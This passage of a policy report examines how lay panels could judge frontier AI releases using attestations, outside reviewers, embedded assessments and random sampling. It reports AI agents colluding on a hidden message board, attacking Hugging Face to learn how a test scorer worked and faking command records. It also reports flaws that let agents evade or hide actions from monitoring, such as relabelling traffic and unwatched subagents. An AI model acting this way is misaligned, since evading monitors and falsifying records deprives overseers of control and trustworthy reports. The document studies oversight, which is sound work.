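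The families tried to reopen the case, but a federal appeals court refused in 2005. The court thought the government's claim could reasonably be read as protecting information about the B-29 itself, which might have been sensitive in the early Cold War, so the families hadn't shown fraud. That reading is possible, but the court was applying a very demanding test for fraud and didn't find that the secrecy had been necessary. On either reading, a judge could have examined the report in private at very little risk, and the argument against relying on the government's word doesn't depend on anyone having lied.

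### Surveillance applications without an opponent

The closest parallel to attested summaries may be the FBI's applications to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for permission to monitor people in secret. A named agent swears, under criminal penalty for lying, that the facts are accurate. Officials approve the application, and the judge normally hears only from the government. Since 2001 the FBI has also required agents to keep a file that supports every factual statement, which auditors can check. The Justice Department's inspector general examined how well these safeguards worked.

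| Inspector general's report | What his staff examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | Four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign | 17 significant errors or omissions |
| March 2020 | 29 applications from eight FBI offices | No supporting file for four; apparent errors or unsupported facts in all 25 others, about 20 each on average |
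| September 2021 | The same 29, and the FBI's wider search for missing files | Over 400 breaches of the rule on supporting files; files missing or incomplete for at least 183 of more than 7,000 applications |

The Page applications went wrong in all three ways. An FBI lawyer altered an email to hide Page's past relationship with another US agency, and later pleaded guilty. Agents left out evidence that favoured Page. Senior officials approved the applications without knowing what was missing.

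In response to the wider audit, the FBI and the Justice Department did their own review and reported 209 errors in the 29 applications to the court, only four of which the department considered material. The inspector general had compared the applications with the files in 2020 without judging whether each error mattered, and the FBI later found support elsewhere for many of the flagged statements. The FBI also pointed out that the applications predated the more than 40 changes its director had ordered after the 2019 report.

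This fairly answers anyone who treats 20 errors per application as 20 false grounds for surveillance, but it is less reassuring about the process. The department judged for itself which errors were material, and four material errors in 29 applications is still about one for every seven. The problems came to light only because an inspector with access to the files checked them. A panel should expect that people will gradually take less care over sworn statements nobody checks, and that an audit needs to separate trivial errors from those that could have changed the decision.

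### What an attestation should contain

For the invented case, a useful attestation might read:

> "I lead biological testing. On 3 June, two biologists and I read all 12 answers. We agreed that 11 repeat textbook material. One of us thought that the twelfth could save a novice some time. We tested only the public version of the model, not partner apps, contractor platforms or internal use. I will answer the panel's questions, and I will correct this statement within ten days if I learn that any of it is wrong."

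An executive should sign as well as the tester, certifying that the company has listed every route to the model and marked which ones it checked. The tester knows what the answers contain, but only the executive can order other departments to search. If a law creates the panel, it could require both to sign under penalty of perjury, so that the signer, and not only the company, could be punished for a deliberate lie.

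The list of unchecked routes would probably do the most to reveal gaps the developer doesn't know about. Anthropic might still have missed its contractor platforms in February, but someone would have had to list every group that used the models, and 50,000 contractors would be hard to leave out. The panel could then refuse to decide until the company had checked the remaining routes, or approve the release on condition that it check them.

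The developer should keep the records behind each attestation. An auditor should later check a random sample of attestations against those records and report which errors could have changed a decision. The audit would come too late to affect the original panel's vote, but the next panel could use it to judge how far to trust the same signer.

Even with a statement like this, the panel would have to rely on the developer's own biologists to assess the twelfth answer, which an outside biologist could read in about a minute.

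## Independent reviewers who see the full evidence

An outside biologist who read the twelfth answer on the panel's behalf would be a trusted intermediary. The panel first writes its questions, and the reviewer then inspects whatever is needed to answer them. The reviewer reports the answers, what the developer refused to show, and whether anything left out could change the panel's decision.

In the invented case, the panel might ask:

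- Would any of the 12 answers save a novice time?
- Do the safeguards also refuse prompts that the developer didn't think of?
- Do the safeguards run on every route to the model?

A useful reply from a reviewer might begin, "I read all 12 answers and sent 500 prompts of my own. The twelfth answer would save a novice about two weeks. I have left out its wording because you don't need it to judge that. The developer would not show me its list of partner apps, so I can't answer your third question." The panel would then know which question was still open and that the developer had withheld the evidence needed to answer it.

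### Three kinds of access

Most outside reviewers test a model through an API, which lets a program send prompts and receive answers. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it API access to the final model, to a version without the usual guardrails, and to the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also gave written answers to a questionnaire about its claims. This kind of access is good for answering the panel's second question, because reviewers can try prompts that the developer never did, but it is poor for answering the third. Someone testing Claude through an ordinary API in early 2026 would probably have found Anthropic's biology filters working and had no reason to suspect that they were off for contractors.

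Reviewers can also read a developer's internal documents and question its staff. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report, METR received existing internal material and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. Reviews like this can go against the developer, as in May 2026, when METR found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk of catastrophe from a model automating research was very low. But a reviewer who reads a company's documents can repeat the company's mistakes. Anthropic didn't know about the contractor gap, so the unredacted report would have contained the same error as the public one.

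For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. The companies also answered a long questionnaire.

Embedded assessments give reviewers the deepest access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) defines them as assessments in which independent evaluators, usually working in the developer's offices, have employee-like access to its internal systems, staff and documents. US nuclear plants, large banks and slaughterhouses already have resident inspectors.

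METR (2026) carried out the first such review at a frontier developer in March, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents. The monitors covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so the tester could avoid them altogether by changing one setting to relabel an agent's traffic. METR thought this flaw would be very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. The tester also found that nobody was monitoring "subagents", helpers that an agent starts, and Anthropic fixed that bug within 24 hours. An embedded reviewer would have had a fair chance of finding the contractor gap too, since it and the relabelling flaw both came from a label that sent traffic around a safeguard.

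### Four levels of assurance

The depth of a review limits what a panel can conclude from it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit can give.

| Level | Status in January 2026 | How much the auditor takes on trust | What a panel could rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best current practice, and the suggested baseline for all frontier AI | A lot of information from the company | Findings about a particular system, if the company's information is accurate |
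| AAL-2 | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers | Less, because the auditor sees more non-public information | Findings about how the whole company manages risk |
| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible | Less again | Firmer findings about the whole company, though serious deception remains possible |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible | Very little | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything material |

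In the invented case, an AAL-1 reviewer could say that 11 of the 12 answers were harmless, but would have to take the developer's word that there were only 12. An AAL-2 reviewer might search the logs for a thirteenth answer. Neither could rule out that someone had altered the logs, so a panel sitting today has to accept that a determined developer could fool its reviewer. Legal penalties and whistleblower protection have to cover that risk.

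*Frontier AI Auditing* has many authors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all review frontier developers. These staff know the work well but have an interest in there being more of it. Brundage and colleagues do acknowledge that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest public account of a reviewer's working conditions. It covers the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, worked on OpenAI's premises. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on a hidden board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The researchers needed access inside the company to conclude, from the agents'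 raw reasoning, that the main motive was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

OpenAI first invited the researchers for two days. After their draft report noted gaps in the data, OpenAI asked them back twice, bringing the total to six days. They started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit OpenAI gave them 1,196, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. Without that visit, the report would have kept the mistake of treating "PHASEONE" as a stage of the agents' project. It was the name of an agent, usually one that had been handing out work to the others.

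Even with six days, much stayed out of reach:

- They couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators could therefore read what the model had done but couldn't test what it would do in other circumstances.
- They couldn't search OpenAI's systems for data themselves and had to ask for it, although OpenAI did supply more on several occasions.
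- They had to keep to seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had added.

The agreed questions left out whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. A panel deciding whether to approve the next model would care more about the omitted questions than about the sequence of events in July.

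The researchers also had far more material than they could read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, or roughly 750,000 words, one person reading full-time would need more than 30 years to read 1,300 of them. The team therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. METR says these agents had much worse judgment than human researchers and that their work was hard to check. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, wrote that their output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

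One of their tasks was to find transcripts in which an agent had faked the record of a command it ran. They flagged 96 transcripts but missed the fakery by the agent that had founded the message board. GPT-5.6 Sol did that search, and 122 of the 1,196 transcripts were its own. METR attributes the misses mostly to the complexity of the fakery, and that is the more likely explanation. Still, a panel should ask its reviewer which findings a person confirmed in the raw record, and whether the developer's own model helped to investigate itself.

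In a separate exercise from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to attack OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. They had access to internal code, documents and some staff, and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. A panel voting in September would have known nothing about the exercise or its findings. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

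### What the reviewer may tell the panel

A reviewer who has seen all the evidence is of little use to a panel if the developer controls the report. Charnock and colleagues compare four options for publishing the findings of an embedded assessment.

| Option | What outsiders learn | What it would give a panel |
|---|---|---|
| No information | Nothing, not even that a review took place | Nothing |
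| Statement that a review occurred | The developer, the purpose and the dates | Possibly false comfort, since a bad review and a good one look the same |
| Summary report | Scope, access, main findings, limitations and recommendations | Enough to judge how far the reviewer's access supports the findings, but not the evidence itself |
| Detailed report | Also the methods, the supporting evidence and the open questions | Enough to follow the reasoning and put it to a second expert |

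They recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer would see a draft and have a limited time to correct errors and ask for redactions. It could remove sensitive information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. The evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction matters to its conclusions. The developer would then publish which recommendations it accepts, when it will carry them out, and why it rejects the others.

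METR already uses a short version of the statement on redactions. The top of its Hugging Face report says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. This is very helpful to readers, but it covers only material that METR saw and OpenAI then cut. A panel also needs a statement of what the reviewer asked for and didn't get.

Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer withdraw before the findings come out. This might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but it could also distort the published record. Suppose reviewers complete ten assessments, four of them unfavourable, and developers block three of those four. Outsiders would see seven reports, six of them favourable, and think the industry was doing much better than it was. A panel should learn about every review a developer has started, including any it stopped.

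The recommendations are for public reports, and a panel bound to secrecy could see more. If a company won't fix a serious problem, Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or a similar body, and finally give a government body a largely unredacted report. They don't mention lay panels, but a panel with legal power over a release could reasonably receive the same report as the government body, minus details that would help an attacker.

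### What the companies did after September

Anthropic has come closer than OpenAI to keeping the promise of employee-like access that both companies made in September 2026.

On 15 October, Anthropic said that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes METR as the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and don't need approval, though Anthropic can redact their reports. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. A panel deciding on the invented model would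 rely most on a reviewer like SecureBio, so the company could block publication of the review that matters most to the panel.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has published its terms in some detail, and they differ a lot from METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
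| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | OpenAI pre-approves contacts, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone else |
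| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR may dispute in public | OpenAI may ask to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

The details on staff come from UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, and from Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In the radio report, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

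Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule guards against gossip and misunderstanding, but it has the same weakness as attested summaries, because the developer decides whether to confirm an inconvenient statement by its own staff. A panel should therefore insist that reviewers have the right to report a refusal.

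Under the other three agreements, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. OpenAI has said that METR's scope will be narrower than METR proposed in October. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a consultant's than to that of a panel's witness. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of partners and OpenAI's decision to do this voluntarily, but concludes that it doesn't meet the company's September pledge, which seems right on the published terms.

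OpenAI says the programme also supports its commitments under the White House accord of 29 September, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes President Trump encouraging companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, and each company chooses its own auditor. By late November there was no public sign that the government had appointed one to check compliance.

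### Money, access and silence

Anthropic says it wants reviewers of its risk reports to be expert in AI safety, free to be candid and without major conflicts of interest. These are sensible criteria, but Anthropic decides who meets them. The first embedded evaluator it named was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty leads the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet.

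METR avoids the payment problem by taking no money for this work, according to its *Featured Research*, though it accepts access and free use of models. In August 2026, METR said it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so the free credits probably wouldn't sway it. Access is harder to replace because donations can't buy it inside OpenAI.

In an unusually frank footnote to the Hugging Face report, METR says that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that its researchers knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These considerations affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its substantive conclusions, and nothing public contradicts them. But lay readers can't check the technical findings themselves, so they rely heavily on tone and emphasis. A panel should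 ask to see the reviewer's first draft alongside the final version.

Employees may also hesitate to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, and reviewers who depend on interviews will learn less from employees who are afraid. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

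Few organisations can do this work, and METR does much of it, including embedded assessments at both Anthropic and OpenAI. If METR has a blind spot, panels judging either company's models could share it. Relying so heavily on METR also makes it an attractive target for attackers. It disclosed two security incidents in August, one involving a stolen key for public models, though it believes nobody reached sensitive information. Having so few reviewers also makes reviews slow. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report 67 and 83 days after the report came out, by which time a panel might have voted.

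Confidentiality terms can also keep a reviewer from saying that something is missing. METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before it could publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the summer exercise on monitoring, METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose that OpenAI had redacted something. It is reasonable to require reviewers to keep confidential content secret, but if they also had to hide that it exists, a panel would believe it had the full report.

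### Reviewers who answer to the panel

Some remedies let developers keep choosing their reviewers but limit the harm this can do. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before anyone moves between a developer and its auditor. They also call for an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that supervises accountants who audit listed companies. Charnock and colleagues add rotation of evaluators and a contractual promise not to sue them for good-faith work. A drawback of rotation is that each new evaluator has to learn systems that take weeks to understand.

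None of this changes whom the reviewer needs to please to get the next job. A panel could change that by choosing the reviewer itself. A regulator would keep a list of accredited bodies and their financial ties. The panel would question a few of them and choose one, and a levy on all large developers would fund the review. The developer could object to a named person on specific security grounds, but the regulator would decide whether the objection was valid.

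Most panel members can't judge a biologist's competence, so the list of candidates has to come first. They can judge whether a candidate answers plainly, admits uncertainty and has worked for the developer. A reviewer who wants to be chosen again might learn to be vivid or alarming, so the regulator should compare reviewers' past reports with what later happened. The panel would also have to choose months before the vote, because the reviewer has to be vetted and learn the systems. The developer could refuse to admit the reviewer unless the law obliges it to.

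Another option is to appoint two reviewers who see the same evidence but have opposing briefs. One would look for the strongest honest case against release, and the other would test whether the developer's safety case holds up against it. Courts that use security-cleared advocates rely on a similar division of labour. If each reviewer independently had a 60% chance of noticing a given flaw, at least one would notice it 84% of the time.

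That figure applies only if the flaw is somewhere in what the reviewers read. Two reviewers with the 285 transcripts OpenAI first supplied would both have lacked the hundreds that came later. The critic should therefore be able to choose its own sample from the developer's systems, and the panel should hear about any request the developer turned down.

Opposed reviewers are hard to find in a field with so few qualified people, and they can mislead a panel because two confident experts may look evenly matched when the evidence strongly favours one of them. The panel could reduce both problems by using a second reviewer only for claims that the decision depends on, and by asking the two to sign a joint statement before they appear. For the twelfth answer, they might agree that it includes a correct step that textbooks leave out, but disagree about whether a novice could carry it out. They would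 also state what evidence would settle the question, such as a supervised laboratory trial with a harmless organism, and how long that would take.

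## Direct inspection by panel members

Panel members couldn't settle the biologists' disagreement about the twelfth answer by reading it, because they don't know which steps a novice would find hard. But they could check whether the biologists had described the answer fairly. Direct inspection takes more of the panel's time than any other tier and carries the highest risk of a leak, so it matters what members can learn from it.

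### Reading, watching and asking

Members read the documents in a supervised reading room, and the documents never leave the building. The organisers provide an index of the whole file, a copy for each reader marked with that reader's number, and an adviser who can explain terms. Members hand in their phones and promise secrecy. Staff lock up members' notes between sessions, so members take away only what they remember and a short list of findings that someone has checked for secrets.

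A guarded room protects only the copies inside it. From February 2016, members of the German parliament could read drafts of a trade agreement between the EU and the United States in a guarded room at the economy ministry. In May, Greenpeace published 248 pages of the drafts. The leak may not have come from that room, because officials elsewhere also had copies. A developer could wrongly blame a panel for a similar leak, and numbered copies would help to clear its members.

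Panel members could also be overloaded with documents, and a developer could hide an awkward page among thousands of dull ones. Members should therefore start from their own questions, use the index to find the relevant documents, and ask an adviser who has seen the file what they have missed.

In a live demonstration, members type prompts and watch the model respond. The developer sets up the exact version it wants to release, with its normal safeguards on, and a biologist holds back any hazardous answer before it reaches the screen. Members can keep a printed record of the rest.

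Demonstrations are easy to stage. In December 2023, Google published a video in which its Gemini model seemed to respond to speech and live footage. Google had given the model still images and written prompts, and shortened the pauses. Panel members can prevent most of this by choosing the prompts themselves and using an ordinary customer account that the developer can't single out.

Even an honest demonstration can mislead. If a model fails on 0.6% of harmful prompts, it will refuse all of 50 such prompts about 74% of the time. If four panels each tried 50 prompts on this model, on average one would see it fail and three would not. The panel that saw a failure might reject the model because of it, and the other three might feel safer than they should. A demonstration is better for showing members what the model is like to use, or for checking a simple claim such as "The safeguards also run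 in our partner's app."

Panel members need more preparation to question staff than it may seem. *Ethics review, reflective equilibrium and reflexivity* describes a useful model, the ethics committees of Britain's National Health Service. Two members read an application closely and lead a discussion of it before the researcher arrives. The chair collects the questions, the researcher comes in to answer them, and the committee then continues deliberating and reaches a decision. This order lets members work out what they don't understand before they hear from a confident expert.

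The developer would give the panel the names and roles of everyone who worked on the tests, and the panel would choose whom to call. Lay members can ask good questions without technical knowledge, such as "Who disagreed with this conclusion?" or "What result would have made you delay the launch?" Panel members would take away a transcript that had been checked for secrets.

A witness might accidentally reveal a hazardous detail, so a security officer should be able to stop an answer and have the witness finish it in private with the panel's biologist. Witnesses may also have rehearsed their answers or fear for their jobs, especially after OpenAI's dismissals in October. The developer should promise in writing not to punish anyone for an honest answer, although this is hard to enforce.

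### What a random sample can find

The panel can also draw a random sample of logs. The developer first numbers every log in a list and gives the panel the total and a digital fingerprint, a short code that would change if anyone altered the list. Members then draw numbers at random in public. The organisers fetch the matching logs, and a reviewer removes personal details and hazardous content. Members keep a tally of what they read, such as "50 read, none of concern", which they can usually publish.

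Panel members who read 50 randomly chosen transcripts can easily miss a rare problem. If one transcript in 1,000 is bad, each has a 0.999 chance of being fine, and the chance that all 50 are fine is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95%. The members would therefore find a bad one only about 5% of the time. In general, if a share p of the items is bad and members read n of them, the chance of finding at least one bad item is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

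The same formula gives a very different result when members check summaries. Suppose a reviewer has summarized several hundred transcripts, and 20% of the summaries are wrong. Members who compare 15 summaries with the original transcripts will find at least one error about 96% of the time.

| Share of items that are bad | Chance of finding at least one in 15 | In 50 | In 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
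| 20% | 96% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 54% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 14% | 39% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 5% | 95% |

Lay inspection is therefore weak at finding rare dangers and strong at testing whether a summariser is reliable. But it tests only whether errors are common. If a reviewer wrote 200 descriptions and got just one wrong, checking 15 would find it 7.5% of the time, even if it was the only description that mattered. A clean result also leaves a lot of room for doubt. If all 15 descriptions are accurate, the true error rate could still be as high as about 18%, and 50 clean transcripts are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%. (Both limits use the usual 95% confidence level.)

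A panel could cover the 3,000 transcripts in the last column of the table by dividing the work. If 100 members each read 30 transcripts of 300 words, they would finish in about 36 minutes. This works only if members recognise bad transcripts. If they notice only half of the bad ones, the chance of catching a danger that occurs once in 1,000 transcripts falls from 95% to about 78%. Most people can tell whether a model refused a request, but few can tell whether a biology answer is correct. Logs of AI agents are also far too long to read this way.

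Members can improve their chances of finding a failure by choosing which group to draw from. Suppose the developer's grading system had missed all 12 failures in the invented case. A random draw of 50 from the 2,000 exchanges would have about a 26% chance of including at least one failure, while a random draw of 10 from the 40 prompts in the weak language would have about a 98% chance. A member who speaks that language might well suggest looking there, even without knowing anything about pathogens.

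All these figures assume that every item on the list has the same chance of selection and that the list is complete. If the developer picks the 50 transcripts itself, the first assumption fails and the panel learns almost nothing from them. The second is harder to guarantee because the developer may not know what it has left out, as happened when Anthropic's July search for break-ins missed a set of runs. The panel's reviewer should therefore compare the length of the list with an independent figure, such as the number of exchanges the developer billed to customers.

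Members can also raise false alarms. If they wrongly reject one in 20 accurate descriptions, 15 checks will produce at least one false alarm more than half the time. The reviewer should have a chance to explain each mismatch, and someone else should decide who is right. Some logs may be distressing, such as those describing suicide or child abuse. Members should be able to pass these to a colleague, because the sample would no longer be random if they skipped them.

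### Outsiders on technical committees

Several kinds of committee already reserve seats for outsiders, who may read confidential technical files much as jurors do in trade-secret cases.

US institutions that do genetic engineering with support from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) must have an institutional biosafety committee (IBC). The University of Kansas Medical Center's *Committee Membership* quotes the rule that the committee needs at least five members. At least two must have no other tie to the institution and must represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment. NIH's *FAQs About IBC Meetings and Minutes* says the committee should consider, among other things, how dangerous the organism is, what the researchers will do to it and how they will contain it. It also recommends that at least one unaffiliated member attend every meeting. When NIH's own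 committee met in April, two of the ten members present were unaffiliated (NIH, 2026).

Institutional biosafety committees can keep research files confidential while disclosing the reasons for their decisions. Under Texas A&M University-San Antonio's *Guidelines for Confidentiality of Records and Access Requests IBC*, every research protocol is confidential, but the committee's deliberations are open to the public. For meetings since June 2025, NIH has required institutions to post the minutes online, including the reasons for particular decisions. Institutions may remove trade secrets and details that would directly compromise security, but not facts that are widely available elsewhere, such as researchers' names. A panel could apply the same rule to its own minutes.

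Some evidence, though old, suggests that outsiders can be trusted with secrets. In 1987, the General Accounting Office (GAO), as Congress's audit agency was then called, surveyed the chairs of institutional biosafety committees, and 261 of 312 replied. GAO's *Role of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (1987) reports that 92% did not agree that unaffiliated members threatened the security of proprietary information. About three-quarters would have kept these members even if the rules hadn't required them.

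This evidence supports a lay panel less than it appears to, because most of the unaffiliated members had backgrounds in genetic engineering and the survey recorded the chairs' opinions rather than actual leaks. Also, only about half of the private companies doing this research had registered a committee with NIH, so the companies most worried about secrecy may not have been in the survey. Still, 63% of private-sector chairs thought unaffiliated members sometimes raised scientific issues that nobody else would have raised, compared with 42% of chairs at public institutions.

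In August 2026, NIH proposed letting one or a few committee members approve certain lower-risk experiments on the whole committee's behalf, which the current rules forbid (NIH, 2026). NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) invited responses until 19 October. The change would save time on routine work, but unaffiliated members might never see the proposals approved this way. A lay panel that delegates part of an inspection to a few members should choose them by lot.

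Some of the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on products such as drugs and medical devices include a consumer representative. FDA (2017) invited people to nominate themselves for these seats, which may be voting or nonvoting, or to have a consumer organisation nominate them. In its guidance, the FDA tells representatives to read the material beforehand, question the presenters from a consumer's point of view and vote if required.

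Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determination to close portions of advisory committee meetings*, the FDA may close only part of a meeting, for as short a time as possible, and only if the head of the agency decides in writing that this is necessary. It must announce the reasons. Voting members may attend when the committee discusses trade secrets. Nonvoting consumer representatives may attend only if they are special government employees, a temporary status that places them under federal ethics law. The Code of Federal Regulations sets the same condition for nonvoting industry representatives to see trade secrets.

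Two more of these rules would suit a panel. If officials let an unauthorised person stay in a closed session, that session becomes open to anyone, so they can't quietly admit a favoured guest. And under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Portions of advisory committee meetings*, a company that presents secret data in a closed session must present in the open part any summary it can lawfully release. The FDA also expects consumer representatives to act as a link to consumer groups, but they can't pass on what they heard in a closed session. Panel members would have the same problem with their families and neighbours.

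### How much lay members influence decisions

Research ethics committees, which US institutions call institutional review boards, provide the most evidence on what lay members do with a technical file. Klitzman's *Institutional Review Board Community Members* explains that federal rules require at least one member whose main concerns are not scientific and at least one with no tie to the institution, though one person can fill both roles. Klitzman interviewed 46 people who helped run or served on these boards and found that some boards let such members review whole research protocols, while others gave them only parts, particularly the patient consent form.

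Lay members tend to concentrate on the consent form even when they have the other documents. In *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH*, nearly three-quarters of the nonscientists who responded considered reviewing the consent form their main duty. The sample was only about 25 people, but *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025), which covered 38 studies, also found that most lay members focused on the consent form and relied heavily on the scientists for everything else.

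Community members can still affect the outcome. One chair told Klitzman that his board gives extra weight to their opinions and postpones a study if its consent form isn't clear. Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012) recorded 17 meetings for *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards* and found that community members were hesitant to act as an application's main reviewer and less active than others as its second or third reviewer. When they had no assigned role, they played a much larger part in the discussion, especially on what patients would be told. This is a reason to ask who wants the job before copying the NHS practice of assigning two close readers.

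Status also matters. Klitzman cites a survey by Sengupta and Lo in which 88% of 32 lay or unaffiliated members had occasionally felt intimidated and disrespected by the scientists on their board. Almost 72% of them held advanced degrees, so a panel chosen by lottery might find the scientists even more intimidating. In *The Silent Majority* (2012), Candilis, Lidz and colleagues studied meetings at eight leading US medical centres and found that chairs and assigned reviewers did most of the talking, while the other members, including scientists, contributed little.

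An important difference is that a panel on frontier AI would consist entirely of lay people, with scientists serving as advisers or witnesses without a vote. That should reduce the pressure on members, though they could still defer to a confident adviser. In one study that Tumilty and colleagues reviewed, nonscientists on ethics boards saw themselves as lacking expertise, whereas members of community advisory boards saw themselves as experts on their own communities. Organisers could encourage the second attitude by telling panel members that their job is to judge what risk is acceptable and that their advisers will handle the biology. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* suggests checking minutes or recordings for voices missing from the debate, which facilitators could do after each session.

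These studies mostly record who spoke and about what. Tumilty and colleagues found little evidence on which mix of members makes a board most effective. Some "community" seats go to experts. Butcher (2020), in *Community Member's Perspective*, describes taking one after more than 50 years as a research scientist.

### Showing the panel the 12 answers

In the invented case, the developer says 11 of the 12 answers repeat textbook material. The panel could check this claim against a cleaned version of all 12.

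An outside biologist would replace each dangerous detail with a description of what it does. A cleaned sentence might read: "The model names [a laboratory technique], warns that beginners usually make [a particular mistake] and explains [how to avoid it]." Lay members could still see and judge the prompt's general approach, such as a claim to be a vaccine researcher, and whether the model hesitated, gave a warning or offered more detail. Because all 12 prompts were in one language, most members would also read a translation, and a biased translator could make an answer sound vaguer than it was.

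A second biologist, who reads the language and did none of the cleaning, would then certify the result:

> "I compared all 12 cleaned versions with the originals. The cleaned versions would not help an attacker, even one who read all 12 together. The changes do not make any answer look safer or more dangerous than it is."

The certificate mentions reading all 12 together because details that are harmless separately can add up to a recipe.

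If both biologists agree that 11 of the originals are harmless, members can read those in full and compare them with the cleaned versions. If the cleaning tended to distort one answer in five, members would find at least one distortion in 11 comparisons about 91% of the time. But the 11 are not a random sample, because they leave out the twelfth answer, which matters most. A biologist could understate that answer even after describing the 11 textbook answers perfectly.

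Two members chosen by lot could read the original version of the twelfth answer in a guarded room. At the leak rate assumed earlier, this adds about a 2% risk of a leak. They could tell the others whether the cleaned version had left out a warning or an offer of further help, but the panel would still have to rely on the biologists to judge whether that version had understated the science.

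## What courts require when evidence is kept from those affected

In court, everyone who decides a case ordinarily sees the evidence behind the decision, and so does each side. By that standard, it would be unusual for two panel members to read the twelfth answer while the others relied on their account. Judges allow some exceptions. Few of their rulings would bind a panel, but their reasons often apply to one.

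### Jurors and secrets

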